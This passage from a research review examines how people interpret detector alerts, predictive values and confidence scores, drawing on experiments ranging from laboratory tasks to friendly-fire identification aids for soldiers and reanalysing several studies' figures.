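| Total score (out of 15) | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.4 |

Compliance here means reporting a threat after an alert without looking at the photographs, and reliance means neither reporting nor looking when there was no alert. Which figure the students saw had no significant effect on trust or compliance but a large effect on reliance. Students who were told that the absence of an alert was correct 92% or 97% of the time mostly kept tracking. Those who saw hit and correct rejection rates kept leaving the tracking task to check the photographs, so they tracked worse and had the lowest total scores. All three groups detected threats about equally well.

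The experiment doesn't show that students mistook the hit rate for the PPV. If they had, those who saw 87% should have complied much more often than those who saw 54%. They did comply more often, but the difference was not significant, and students who saw the overall accuracy complied just as often.

Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal reliance rate when 92% of silences are correct, which is again probability matching. The students couldn't tell which silences were missed threats, so the best policy was to check either every silence or none, depending on how many tracking points they lost per check.

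Showing overall accuracy led to about the same total scores as showing predictive values, but probably only because threats were common. If only 2% of trials had contained a threat, the stronger detector's overall accuracy would still have been about 89%, while its PPV would have fallen from 78% to 14%. It is therefore better for a weapon display to show two predictive values, one for alerts and one for silence. Both depend on the base rate of threats where the crew is working, and they will be wrong if the base rate used to calculate them is wrong.

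Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alarm for faulty products. The students knew the share of faulty products and the penalty for each error. Those who saw the predictive values for each setting lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw hit and false alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was significant, so the study did not show that predictive values helped more than hit and false alarm rates.

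Students given predictive values moved the threshold almost as far as they should have when the share of faulty products changed. But when the penalty for a false alarm rose from less than half the penalty for a miss to more than twice as much, students in all groups shifted the threshold by less than 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, while the best shift was 1.7. The students with predictive values set thresholds roughly as if they wanted to be right as often as possible, regardless of the penalty for each error. An operator could make the same mistake and attack because the target is probably real, even though a wrongful attack is so harmful that the threshold should be much higher. Displaying a PPV can correct for the rarity of targets, but someone still has to set the threshold for action.

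### Counts or percentages

A display can show the same PPV as "27%" or as "18 of 67 alerts". Psychologists call counts natural frequencies when they preserve the base rate, as the counts in the launcher example did by starting from 1,000 vehicles.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students base-rate problems. The students reasoned correctly in 46% of cases with natural frequencies and 16% with percentages. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles and estimated lower rates, about 24% and 4%. This is a large improvement, but about three quarters of answers were still wrong with natural frequencies.

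Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that human minds evolved to learn from events encountered one at a time, so people handle counts more naturally than percentages. Supporters of the nested-sets theory think counts help because they make it obvious that the 18 true alerts are part of the 67, and expect any format that shows this to work as well. Girotto and Gonzalez (2001), in *Solving Probabilistic and Statistical Problems*, found that people also reasoned well about a single case when the problem stated the numbers of chances and showed how they fitted together. McDowell and Jacobs found that diagrams and simpler layouts improved answers with both counts and percentages. These results fit the nested-sets theory more easily, though they don't rule out the other explanation. If the theory is right, a drawing of 67 dots with 18 filled in could help as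 much as the counts.

Most of this research tests whether people can work out a PPV from other figures. A display that shows the PPV has already done that calculation, so "18 of 67" may have little advantage over "27%". Du and colleagues used percentages and suggested comparing them with counts in a later study. Counts from real records do show how much evidence there is. "3 of 11" and "300 of 1,100" are both 27%, but the first is a much weaker basis for a decision.

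### When targets are rare

People miss a larger share of the objects they are searching for when those objects are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In this low-prevalence effect, people tend to stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they answer "yes", which is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

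The effect seems to contradict base rate neglect, since these searchers responded strongly to the base rate. A likely explanation is that they had experienced it over many images, whereas people who neglect a base rate have usually only read it. A crew could therefore make both errors, first believing too many alerts in its early days in a quiet sector, then overlooking a real launcher after weeks of false alerts.

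A detector also makes the targets it misses harder for people to find. Among the vehicles that the launcher detector leaves unmarked in the sparse sector, one in 467 is a launcher, a far lower rate than in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues.

People also find it hard to disregard alerts they know are poor. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings throughout the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information participants were judging. A box drawn around a vehicle is integrated in this way, unlike a light at the edge of the screen.

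Biased advice may also change what operators expect to see. In an online experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants diagnosed colds, influenza or dengue from lists of symptoms, then saw a program's diagnosis and could change their answer. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. One version of the program was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the other mostly on dengue cases. Each version was wrong in half of the cases shown.

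The dengue-heavy version doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold after seeing its advice. As the session went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice. Yet they were wary of this version, switching to its answer only 12% of the time when they were wrong at first and it was right, compared with 55% for the balanced version. The cases in the dengue-heavy set also leaned towards dengue, so some of the extra dengue answers may have been correct. If the effect is real, target recognition software trained on too many launchers could lead operators to expect launchers even among vehicles it has not marked.

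### Students, screeners and soldiers

The low-prevalence effect has the best support outside laboratory experiments on students. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* that trained screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Screeners search images for weapons, and although they aren't soldiers, there is little reason to think that military training would remove the effect.

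The experiments that varied or disclosed the PPV are further from military work. Manzey, Du, Botzer and their colleagues all tested students rather than trained military operators. As in the experiments on graded alerts, targets were also far more common than in most military work. A crew that can't learn the PPV from experience would depend much more on the figure on its display.

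## Laboratory experiments on numerical confidence scores

A confidence score varies from one object to the next, whereas a predictive value is the same for every alert of one kind. In principle, the score can therefore help an operator decide which outputs to accept and which to doubt. Two older experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether it does.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more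 likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 people predict strangers' incomes with software's help. The display gave the software's confidence as the number of times out of ten that it would be right. People followed high-confidence predictions more often than low-confidence ones, so the score improved trust calibration. It did not make their joint decisions with the software more accurate.

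Both results can hold, because a low score is useful only to someone who has a better way to decide. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people in the income experiment also struggled with the cases where the software had low confidence. Suppose the software is right in 63 of 70 high-confidence cases and 18 of 30 low-confidence cases. Someone who always follows it gets 81 right, and so does someone who follows it only in the high-confidence cases and decides the other 30 alone with the same 60% accuracy. If that person were 80% accurate on those 30 cases, the total would rise to 87.

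The pilots could do better because they could see how the aircraft responded to what they had just done. This feedback is probably the main reason the results differed, although the experiments also differed in the task, the stakes and the participants' training.

### Learning what a score is worth

The earlier tests of target recognition software showed that raw scores are often too high. This would matter less if operators learned to correct for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn this.

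The researchers recruited 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, a participant watched moving dots for one second, then saw which colour the software had judged more numerous and its confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the software was correct and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help. The software was right half the time in every group, but how its scores related to its correctness differed between groups. The typical scores in the table follow from the distributions the researchers used.

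| Relation | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, participants with the overconfident software accepted 62% of its wrong outputs. By the end, they accepted only 19% of the wrong outputs, but 92% of the correct ones. They had learned to treat a score of 50% as a sign that the output was probably wrong.

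In the reversed group, 44% of participants did not learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers counted someone as a non-learner if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower.

To explain the learning, they fitted a model with two quantities for each person, baseline trust $b$ and sensitivity to the score $w$. If $c$ is the displayed confidence and $v$ is how likely the person thinks the software is to be right, then

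$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Someone who takes every score at face value has $b = 0$ and $w = 1$. A lower $b$ means doubting every output more, and a $w$ of zero means ignoring the score. The average participant began with a $b$ of 0.60 and a $w$ of 0.69, and so would treat a displayed 50% as about 65% and a displayed 90% as about 89%.

After each trial, the model compares the belief with the result. With $g = 1$ if the software was right and $g = 0$ if it was wrong, the error is $g - v$, and both quantities shift in proportion to it:

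$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ differ from person to person and depend on whether the software was right. In the overconfident group, the average rates after a wrong output were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. If the software shows 90% and is wrong, the error is −0.89, so baseline trust $b$ falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and sensitivity $w$ from 0.69 to 0.59. The next displayed 90% produces a belief of about 82% instead of 89%. By the last trial, this group's baseline trust fell to −1.9 and its sensitivity rose to nearly 3. With those values, a displayed 50% produces a belief of about 13%, and a displayed 90% produces one of nearly 99%.

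The model matched participants' answers on 75% of trials. In the model, learners given reversed scores ended with a sensitivity of about −2, so they treated high scores as evidence of error. Non-learners' sensitivity ended near zero, which means that most of them more or less stopped using the misleading scores rather than continuing to believe them.

These results suggest that operators may be able to correct for steady overconfidence, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The scores separated right outputs from wrong ones so cleanly that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of trials correctly. The Air Force program was right about a quarter of the time. If it gave nearly every object a score near 90%, a crew could have learned to distrust it in general, but the scores would not have helped them tell which labels were wrong.

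Participants also learned the correct answer immediately after every trial, including those in which they had judged the software wrong. Targeting operators rarely get such feedback. A crew that inspects only vehicles scored above 80% may discover that those scores are too high, but it won't find out how many vehicles scored at 40% were launchers. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, and they did not test whether it lasts beyond one session or carries over to a different system. A crew might have to relearn how to interpret the scores after a software update or a move to a new theatre.

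The accuracy people observe seems to influence them more than the confidence a display states. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the software's stated confidence affected whether people believed a prediction was correct, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted predictions. An operator who sees a few early successes could therefore start to accept most outputs, whatever their confidence scores.

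### The operator's own confidence

To use a low score well, operators also have to know how good their own judgment is. The software's score may distort that self-assessment.

In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with software and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each one. The software was right in 80% of cases, and its average confidence score was also 80%. The participants' own accuracy was about 64% throughout.

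Participants' average confidence moved towards the software's average confidence score while they worked with it, and stayed closer to that score when they worked alone again. The same happened to people who only watched the software decide. Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect.

Before the software appeared, more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards, the correlation was close to zero. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the software, so moving further towards its confidence score would have made them more overconfident.

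Every group saw the software's scores, so the experiment can't fully separate their effect from that of practice or of having a machine's help. Including a group that saw the predictions without scores would have made the scores' effect clearer. The researchers argue that there was no general boost to confidence, because some of the most confident participants became less confident. But very high ratings often fall towards the average when people rate themselves again.

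In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also more confident in their own decisions when the software's certainty was high. The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and some of it may have been justified if the more certain advice was more often right.

Higher confidence can make an operator harder to correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with 27 participants, in which each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the software. An operator who becomes more confident without becoming more skilled might therefore reject good advice.

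The effect could be more harmful in a system that automatically adopts the answer of whichever party is more confident. Li and colleagues tried this rule with some participants. The worse these participants were at judging their own accuracy, the less accurate the joint decisions were (a correlation of −0.43). The correlation was weaker (−0.22) where participants made the final decision themselves.

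### Changing the number or its format

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* tested whether calibrating the software changes people's decisions as well as their trust, as it should if they act on the scores. In its rain forecasting task, people rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In a second task, they played loan officers, with a small bonus for good decisions and a small penalty for bad ones. Calibration hardly changed how closely their choices followed the predictions.

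That result is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. The researchers measured the correlation between predictions and choices, which shows whether people become more willing to act as the score rises, but not whether they start acting at the right score. The correlation could be high both for a crew that fires at every score above 80% and for one that fires only above 95%. The calibration method also kept the predictions in the same order, so the correlation might have been similar before and after even if people had read the scores perfectly.

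A different adjustment, exaggerating the displayed probabilities, did make people's choices follow the predictions more closely in both tasks. It was based on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, which holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. On the curve used in the experiment, a displayed 90% feels like about 79%. The researchers exaggerated the probabilities so that what people perceived would match the calibrated value.

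This remedy would be risky for a weapon display. On the same curve, an object with an 86% probability of being a target would appear at 95% or above. An operator with orders to attack only at 95% would then attack below that threshold, and anyone who copied the number into a report would pass on a false figure. The paper also cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which software that overstated its confidence led to more accurate joint decisions. Overstating confidence can help when people reject too much good advice, but it would worsen the decisions of operators who already accept too much of the software's advice.

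Designers can also replace the number with a colour. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people chose replies to customers' emails from eight options ranked by software. Half saw a decimal score beside each option and the other half saw a traffic light. Workload ratings and results on most emails did not differ significantly between the two formats, but the formats had opposite effects on two emails whose correct reply was ranked second.

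For one of these emails, the top two scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both options had a yellow light. With the lights, 45 of 51 people chose the correct reply, compared with only 35 of 53 with the numbers, perhaps because false precision made one option look like a clear winner. For the other email, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, shown as yellow and red lights. Here 51 of 53 people were correct with the numbers, compared with 43 of 51 with the lights. The red light may have made it look as if the software had ruled out the second option. These explanations are guesses, since there was only one email of each kind, but they fit the way numbers can exaggerate a small difference and colours can hide one or turn it into a sharp boundary.

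### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Researchers use several measures to judge a confidence display, and a display can do well on one and badly on another. Trust is what people report about the software. Agreement with correct advice is how often they follow the software when it is right. The accuracy of the human-machine pair is how often the final decision is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, shows how easily these measures are confused. It lists accuracy as a measure of reliance on software, alongside the share of decisions that agree with the software and the share that people switch to match it.

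Appropriate dependence means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, though rejecting it helps only if people then find the right answer. Cohen and colleagues measured all of this in two further experiments, one with visual puzzles and one with questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. Participants saw an answer from software that was right in six of ten cases. The answer appeared either alone or with other information, such as a probability for each possible answer or an explanation written by a language model.

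| Task and display | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy of the pair | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | not reported |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |
| LSAT, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |

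The accuracy of the pair is calculated from the two columns before it. When people saw probabilities on the visual puzzles, for example, it was 0.6 × 75.8% plus 0.4 × 37.5%, or 60.5%. Someone who measured only agreement with correct advice would prefer the written explanation for those puzzles, but people who saw it corrected fewer than one in five of the software's errors.

Showing people probabilities did not make them significantly more accurate in either task than showing them only the software's answer. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities did worse than the software alone would have, yet they rated their trust in it at 4 out of 5. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The comparison in the visual task was also imperfect, because half the answers shown to the answer-only group came from a different model.

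The probabilities for the visual puzzles did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule on the results, which accepted the software's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule's accuracy would have been 69.5%, nine percentage points higher than the participants achieved with the same numbers on the screen. All of the gain came from following correct advice more often, because the rule corrected slightly fewer errors than the participants did. The researchers applied the rule to answers they had already collected, so it may do less well on new puzzles.

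### What has to be true for a score to help

A score can help only if it tends to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw simulated advice with a label of high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. When correct advice had a high label or wrong advice had a low one, participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw it. When the labels were the wrong way round, it rose by only 2 points.

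Fregosi and colleagues compared helpful confidence labels with misleading ones and found that people followed both. An odds-based measure of the tendency to reject correct advice was 0.54 for the helpful labels and 6.29 for the misleading ones. An operator could likewise reject a correct warning about a launcher because it came with a low score. The researchers call the two kinds of case "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but the experiment didn't compare calibrated software with uncalibrated software. Every participant saw both kinds of case, and even software with perfectly calibrated scores gives some wrong answers a high score.

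A confidence score has to separate right answers from wrong ones when the operator and the software disagree, because when they agree, the operator will usually make the same decision whatever the score is. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI, Take the Wheel* with 23 experienced quiz players in competitive matches. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams did better with this help than people or software did alone. But when the humans and the software disagreed, choosing an answer by the software's confidence was barely better than chance. On one question, an AI teammate gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence, while the other gave the right one with 87%.

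The operator also needs other evidence that is at least partly independent of the software's, such as a second sensor, knowledge of the area or a patrol report. When one AI teammate repeated a quiz team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to a correct answer 64.5% of the time.

The last requirement is time. Markus and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had to slow down to process information about uncertainty. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment typically took about nine minutes for the whole session, or at most 11 seconds per trial, and their only task was to judge the score. A rifleman usually can't spend that long on a number, although a targeting analyst can.

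## Experiments with target recognition aids for soldiers

A soldier with a rifle may have three seconds to decide whether a figure is an enemy or someone from their own side. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003). The US Army then developed devices to help troops identify their own side, and researchers have tested simulated versions of them on soldiers and civilians.

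### What "unknown" means

The main device is the interrogator. In the infantry version, a laser on the rifle sends a coded signal towards a person, and a radio transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet sends back a coded reply. The soldier with the rifle then hears or sees "friend". If no valid reply arrives, the device reports "unknown".

The aid never reports "enemy" because a target without a working transponder may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friendly soldier whose transponder has a flat battery or a broken antenna. Allied troops may not have transponders at all. Kogler cites an estimate of nearly 99% for hardware reliability but expects it to be lower in combat for these reasons.

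Suppose a platoon in a village sees 60 friendly soldiers, 30 civilians and 10 enemies, and 90% of the friendly soldiers have working transponders. The interrogator shows "friend" for 54 people and "unknown" for the other 46, who are the 30 civilians, the 10 enemies and 6 friendly soldiers. Only 22% of the people marked "unknown" are enemies. A soldier who reads "unknown" as "enemy" has confused this PPV with the hit rate, which is 100% because no enemy sends a reply.

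If $f$, $n$ and $e$ are the numbers of friends, civilians and enemies, and $r$ is the share of friends whose reply arrives, then

$$P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{unknown}) = \frac{e}{e + n + (1-r)f}.$$

Better transponders would hardly help in this village. Even if every friendly soldier replied, only 25% of the "unknown" people would be enemies, because most of the others are civilians and the device can't distinguish civilians from enemies.

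A "friend" report is much stronger evidence than no reply, because an enemy would have to capture a transponder or fake its signal to produce one. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, warn that soldiers could misinterpret the negative result. Their simulated interrogator was a box on the rifle that lit up blue for a friend and otherwise stayed dark. A dark box looks the same whether the target sent no reply, the soldier forgot to press the button or the battery died. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian research, says it is especially important for a manual device to confirm that it has been activated.

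### Live fire at Aberdeen

Kogler tested an interrogator in a live-fire experiment. Twelve military police soldiers fired M16 rifles at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Ten silhouettes in each run had an enemy camouflage pattern and five had the standard US one. The soldiers had orders to shoot every enemy on sight and avoid shooting friends. They pressed a switch on the rifle to interrogate a target and heard "friend" or "unknown" in a headset.

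Each soldier did the task without the aid, with an aid at "100% reliability" and with an aid at "60% reliability", and knew which condition applied. They also wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light. The table totals Kogler's results for all 12 soldiers.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot, no aid | Friends shot, 60% aid | Friends shot, 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
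| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The perfect aid eliminated friendly fire, but the range had no civilians. Because every friend replied, "unknown" always meant "enemy", and a soldier could safely shoot at every "unknown" target. Doing the same in the village would kill civilians.

The "60%" is also easy to misread. The aid recognized three of the five friends and reported "unknown" for the other two and for all 10 enemies, so 10 of its 12 "unknown" reports (83%) were for enemies. A soldier who read 60% as the chance that an "unknown" target was an enemy would have been too cautious.

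Kogler's figures also suggest how often soldiers shot friends whose transponders had failed. They don't show which friends were shot, but two friends were reported as "unknown" in each run with the 60% aid, and no soldier shot more than two friends in any of those runs. If the friends they shot were the "unknown" ones, the soldiers shot 38 of 72 such friends (53%), compared with 46% of friends when they had no aid. The percentage was higher with the aid at each light level (38% against 33%, 50% against 37%, and 71% against 68%). With 12 soldiers, these differences are too small to show that the aid put unrecognized friends in more danger, but there is no sign that it protected them.

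The soldiers must still have been looking at the camouflage as well as relying on the aid. With the clearest goggles and the 60% aid, they fired at 87% of the enemies but, on the same assumption, at only 38% of the friends reported as "unknown". With the darkest goggles, the figures were 88% and 71%.

After each run, the soldiers rated how much they had relied on their eyes rather than the aid. With the 60% reliable aid, they attributed an average of 60% of their reliance to eyesight in the clearest goggles and 23% in the darkest. With the perfect aid, the averages were 48% and 12%. The goggles had a significant effect, but the aid's reliability did not. The soldiers seem to have adjusted more to how well they could see than to what they had heard about the aid.

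Using the aid didn't slow the soldiers down. Interrogating a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but the first shot at an enemy came after 3.3 seconds with the aid and 3.4 without it, and the soldiers missed about one enemy in ten either way. A real firefight would be harder, because a soldier would face several people at once and would have to aim a rifle at each one to find out who was a friend.

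### Too much dependence, or the right amount?

Kogler's experiment followed a laboratory study by Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in which 91 college students viewed 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had help from an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time (Kogler gives the highest level as 100%). Kogler reports that relying on the aid too much (misuse) was more common than relying on it too little (disuse), even when the aid was poor.

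An ideal operator could produce that result too, without trusting the aid blindly. Suppose an ideal operator has a $d'$ of 1.5, soldiers appear in half the slides, and the operator's evidence is independent of the aid's. If the aid is right 90% of the time, the operator seldom overrules it, and so errs on 76% of the slides where the aid is wrong and 1% of those where it is right. With a 60% aid, the figures are 32% and 15%. Counting the first kind of error as misuse and the second as disuse would show more misuse in both cases, even though the operator couldn't have done better.

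The study also found that the students were not especially sensitive to the aid's reliability, which is better evidence of a problem. An ideal operator would overrule an aid that was 60% reliable far more readily than one that was 90% reliable.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) needed a measure that separated sensible dependence from excessive dependence. They used response bias, the general readiness to shoot whatever the target is. If $H$ is the share of enemies a participant shoots and $F$ the share of friends, a common measure is

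$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A positive $c$ means reluctance to shoot, and a negative $c$ means readiness to shoot. The researchers calculated the best possible bias for each condition and compared participants' bias with it, so that following a good aid did not count as an error.

The best bias depends on the aid. When Kogler's 60% aid reported "unknown", the target was an enemy five times as often as a friend. If both errors are equally bad, an ideal soldier shoots at an "unknown" target unless its appearance favours "friend" by more than 5 to 1. If shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy, the ideal soldier shoots only if the appearance favours "enemy" by at least 2 to 1. A soldier who shoots more readily than that gives "unknown" too much weight.

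### Telling users how reliable the aid is

Bryant reports that Wang and colleagues found that participants had difficulty estimating the interrogator's reliability for themselves. Those who believed the interrogator was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to depend on it, but the direct link between belief and dependence was weak. When the researchers told participants the true reliability, their trust and dependence became appropriate.

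A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and the form of its feedback. These changes affected participants' trust but generally not how much they depended on the aid. A designer who collected only trust ratings might have chosen one version over another for no practical benefit.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then showed the aid's reliability in the display itself. They compared a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell with a gauge that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared displays that combined reliability with the target's identity and displays that kept the two separate. The fading graphic made participants better at telling friends from enemies, and the combined displays led them to rely on the aid more appropriately.

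Bryant's summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for these experiments, so it supports the direction of the results but not their importance. The advantage of the combined display is plausible, because a participant could see identity and reliability at one glance. But integrated warnings are harder to ignore, so a combined display that showed the wrong reliability might mislead more than a separate gauge would.

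A real interrogator would also need a source for the reliability figure. A soldier needs to know the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy, which depends on how many friendly troops have working transponders and how many civilians are nearby. Experimenters can fix both numbers in a laboratory, but in a village they could change within an hour.

### When a warning doesn't help

Wang and colleagues' participants benefited from knowing the aid's reliability, but participants in a later Canadian experiment did not benefit from knowing an aid's weakness. In that experiment, by Bryant and Smith, 24 civilian volunteers played a modified video game with a simulated rifle interrogator, a hand-held tracker that showed the positions of friendly soldiers, or no aid. They shot more enemies and fewer friends with either aid than without one, and neither aid was more effective than the other.

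In a second experiment, again with 24 people, the tracker's positions were sometimes ten seconds old. Participants then shot significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 15 metres in ten seconds, and someone who knows about the delay still does not know in which direction. Bryant and Smith write that existing trackers typically lag by several minutes, in which time the same soldier could walk several hundred metres. A general warning about the delay does not solve this problem, which is one reason designers have looked for map symbols that show uncertainty about each unit separately.

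The exact shooting rates in such simulations are unlikely to apply to combat, because instructions can shift them. In earlier pilot studies, participants were overly cautious because they worried about shooting friendly soldiers, so Bryant and Smith told their participants that the enemy was about to attack an orphanage. Comparisons between displays are more reliable, since all participants heard the same story.

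### Friends who look like enemies

After an "unknown" report, a soldier has to judge by uniform, weapon and behaviour, which can also mislead. For *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) recruited 30 people to play a similar game, though the degrees of freedom in their statistics imply that they analysed 24. Friends and enemies differed in their uniforms, rifles, walking direction and whether they paused. In eight of the ten blocks, two of the ten friends or two of the ten enemies had one feature of the other side.

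Participants shot more than 80% of enemies in every block, and 15% to 25% of friends. The borrowed features did not significantly change participants' sensitivity or the share of friends they shot. Response bias differed between blocks, but never significantly from the bias in the first, ordinary block.

Bryant and Smith's formula for $c$, given above, implies that participants became more ready to shoot when some friends resembled enemies, although Bryant and Smith conclude the opposite. In three of the four blocks where friends had an enemy feature, $c$ was negative, which means readiness to shoot. The highest hit rate also came in one of these blocks, when two friends walked towards the participant as enemies did. The shifts were small, but the experiment does not support the idea that people become more reluctant to shoot when they learn that friends can resemble enemies.

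### A gauge of threat probability

An interrogator gives one of two results. Gardony and colleagues tested whether soldiers would do better with a graded estimate, using the gauge that runs from certainly friendly to certainly enemy. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers wore virtual reality headsets and watched one figure at a time walk towards them from 50 or 75 metres away. Each figure wore friendly camouflage, enemy camouflage or a blend of the two. The soldiers had to identify it as friendly or enemy while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

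Every soldier did the task under three conditions, with a plain box around the figure, with the bar gauge and with the ten-dot gauge. The gauges changed ten times a second, showing a series of possible values instead of one average, so that the amount of movement conveyed the uncertainty. As the figure approached, the estimate became more accurate and less uncertain. The researchers expected both gauges to reduce errors, and the dots, which show a count, to work best.

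The researchers analysed data from 29 soldiers. They excluded four others for discomfort, very poor performance or incomplete data. They also discarded blocks in which eye tracking suggested drowsiness, which eliminated three more soldiers.

There was little evidence that the display changed the overall error rate. The figures' pattern and starting distance mattered much more. Soldiers were wrong about 48% of figures in an almost even blend of the two patterns, compared with 27% of those in a pure pattern. They were wrong about 40% of figures that started far away, compared with 30% of those that started nearer.

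The gauges seemed to change which errors soldiers made about distant figures in pure camouflage. The first two columns below are the paper's estimates, and the last two are calculated from those estimates, assuming half the figures were friendly.

| Display | "Enemy" calls that were wrong | "Friendly" calls that were wrong | Friends called "enemy", per 100 | Enemies called "friendly", per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
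| Box | 18% | 38% | 10 | 55 |
| Bar | 39% | 39% | 39 | 39 |
| Dots | 33% | 37% | 29 | 42 |

With the box, soldiers' "enemy" calls were wrong less often than their "friendly" calls. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as a conservative bias, probably learned in training that stresses the danger of friendly fire. The difference disappeared with the gauges, and they conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when they couldn't see the target well.

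The estimates fit a loss of caution, since soldiers called both more enemies and more friends "enemy". But a loss of caution alone should have produced fewer errors. The error rates for the box imply a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.2. If soldiers had kept that sensitivity and only stopped favouring "friendly", about 28% of each kind of call would have been wrong, rather than the 39% that were wrong with the bar. The figures imply a $d'$ of about 0.6 for the bar and about 0.8 for the dots, so soldiers may also have become worse at telling friends from enemies. On these numbers, the bar helped them recognize 16 more enemies in every 100 but led them to call 29 more friends in every 100 "enemy".

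There is too little data to settle the question. The paper's 95% intervals for wrong "enemy" calls overlap, at 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots. For the bar, the table gives an estimate of 39% but an interval of 1% to 22%, so at least one is wrong. The same interval appears in the row for nearby figures with the plain box, so it may be a copying error. The 39% also fits the paper's comparison between the two kinds of call, but the bar's figure remains unreliable until the researchers correct the table.

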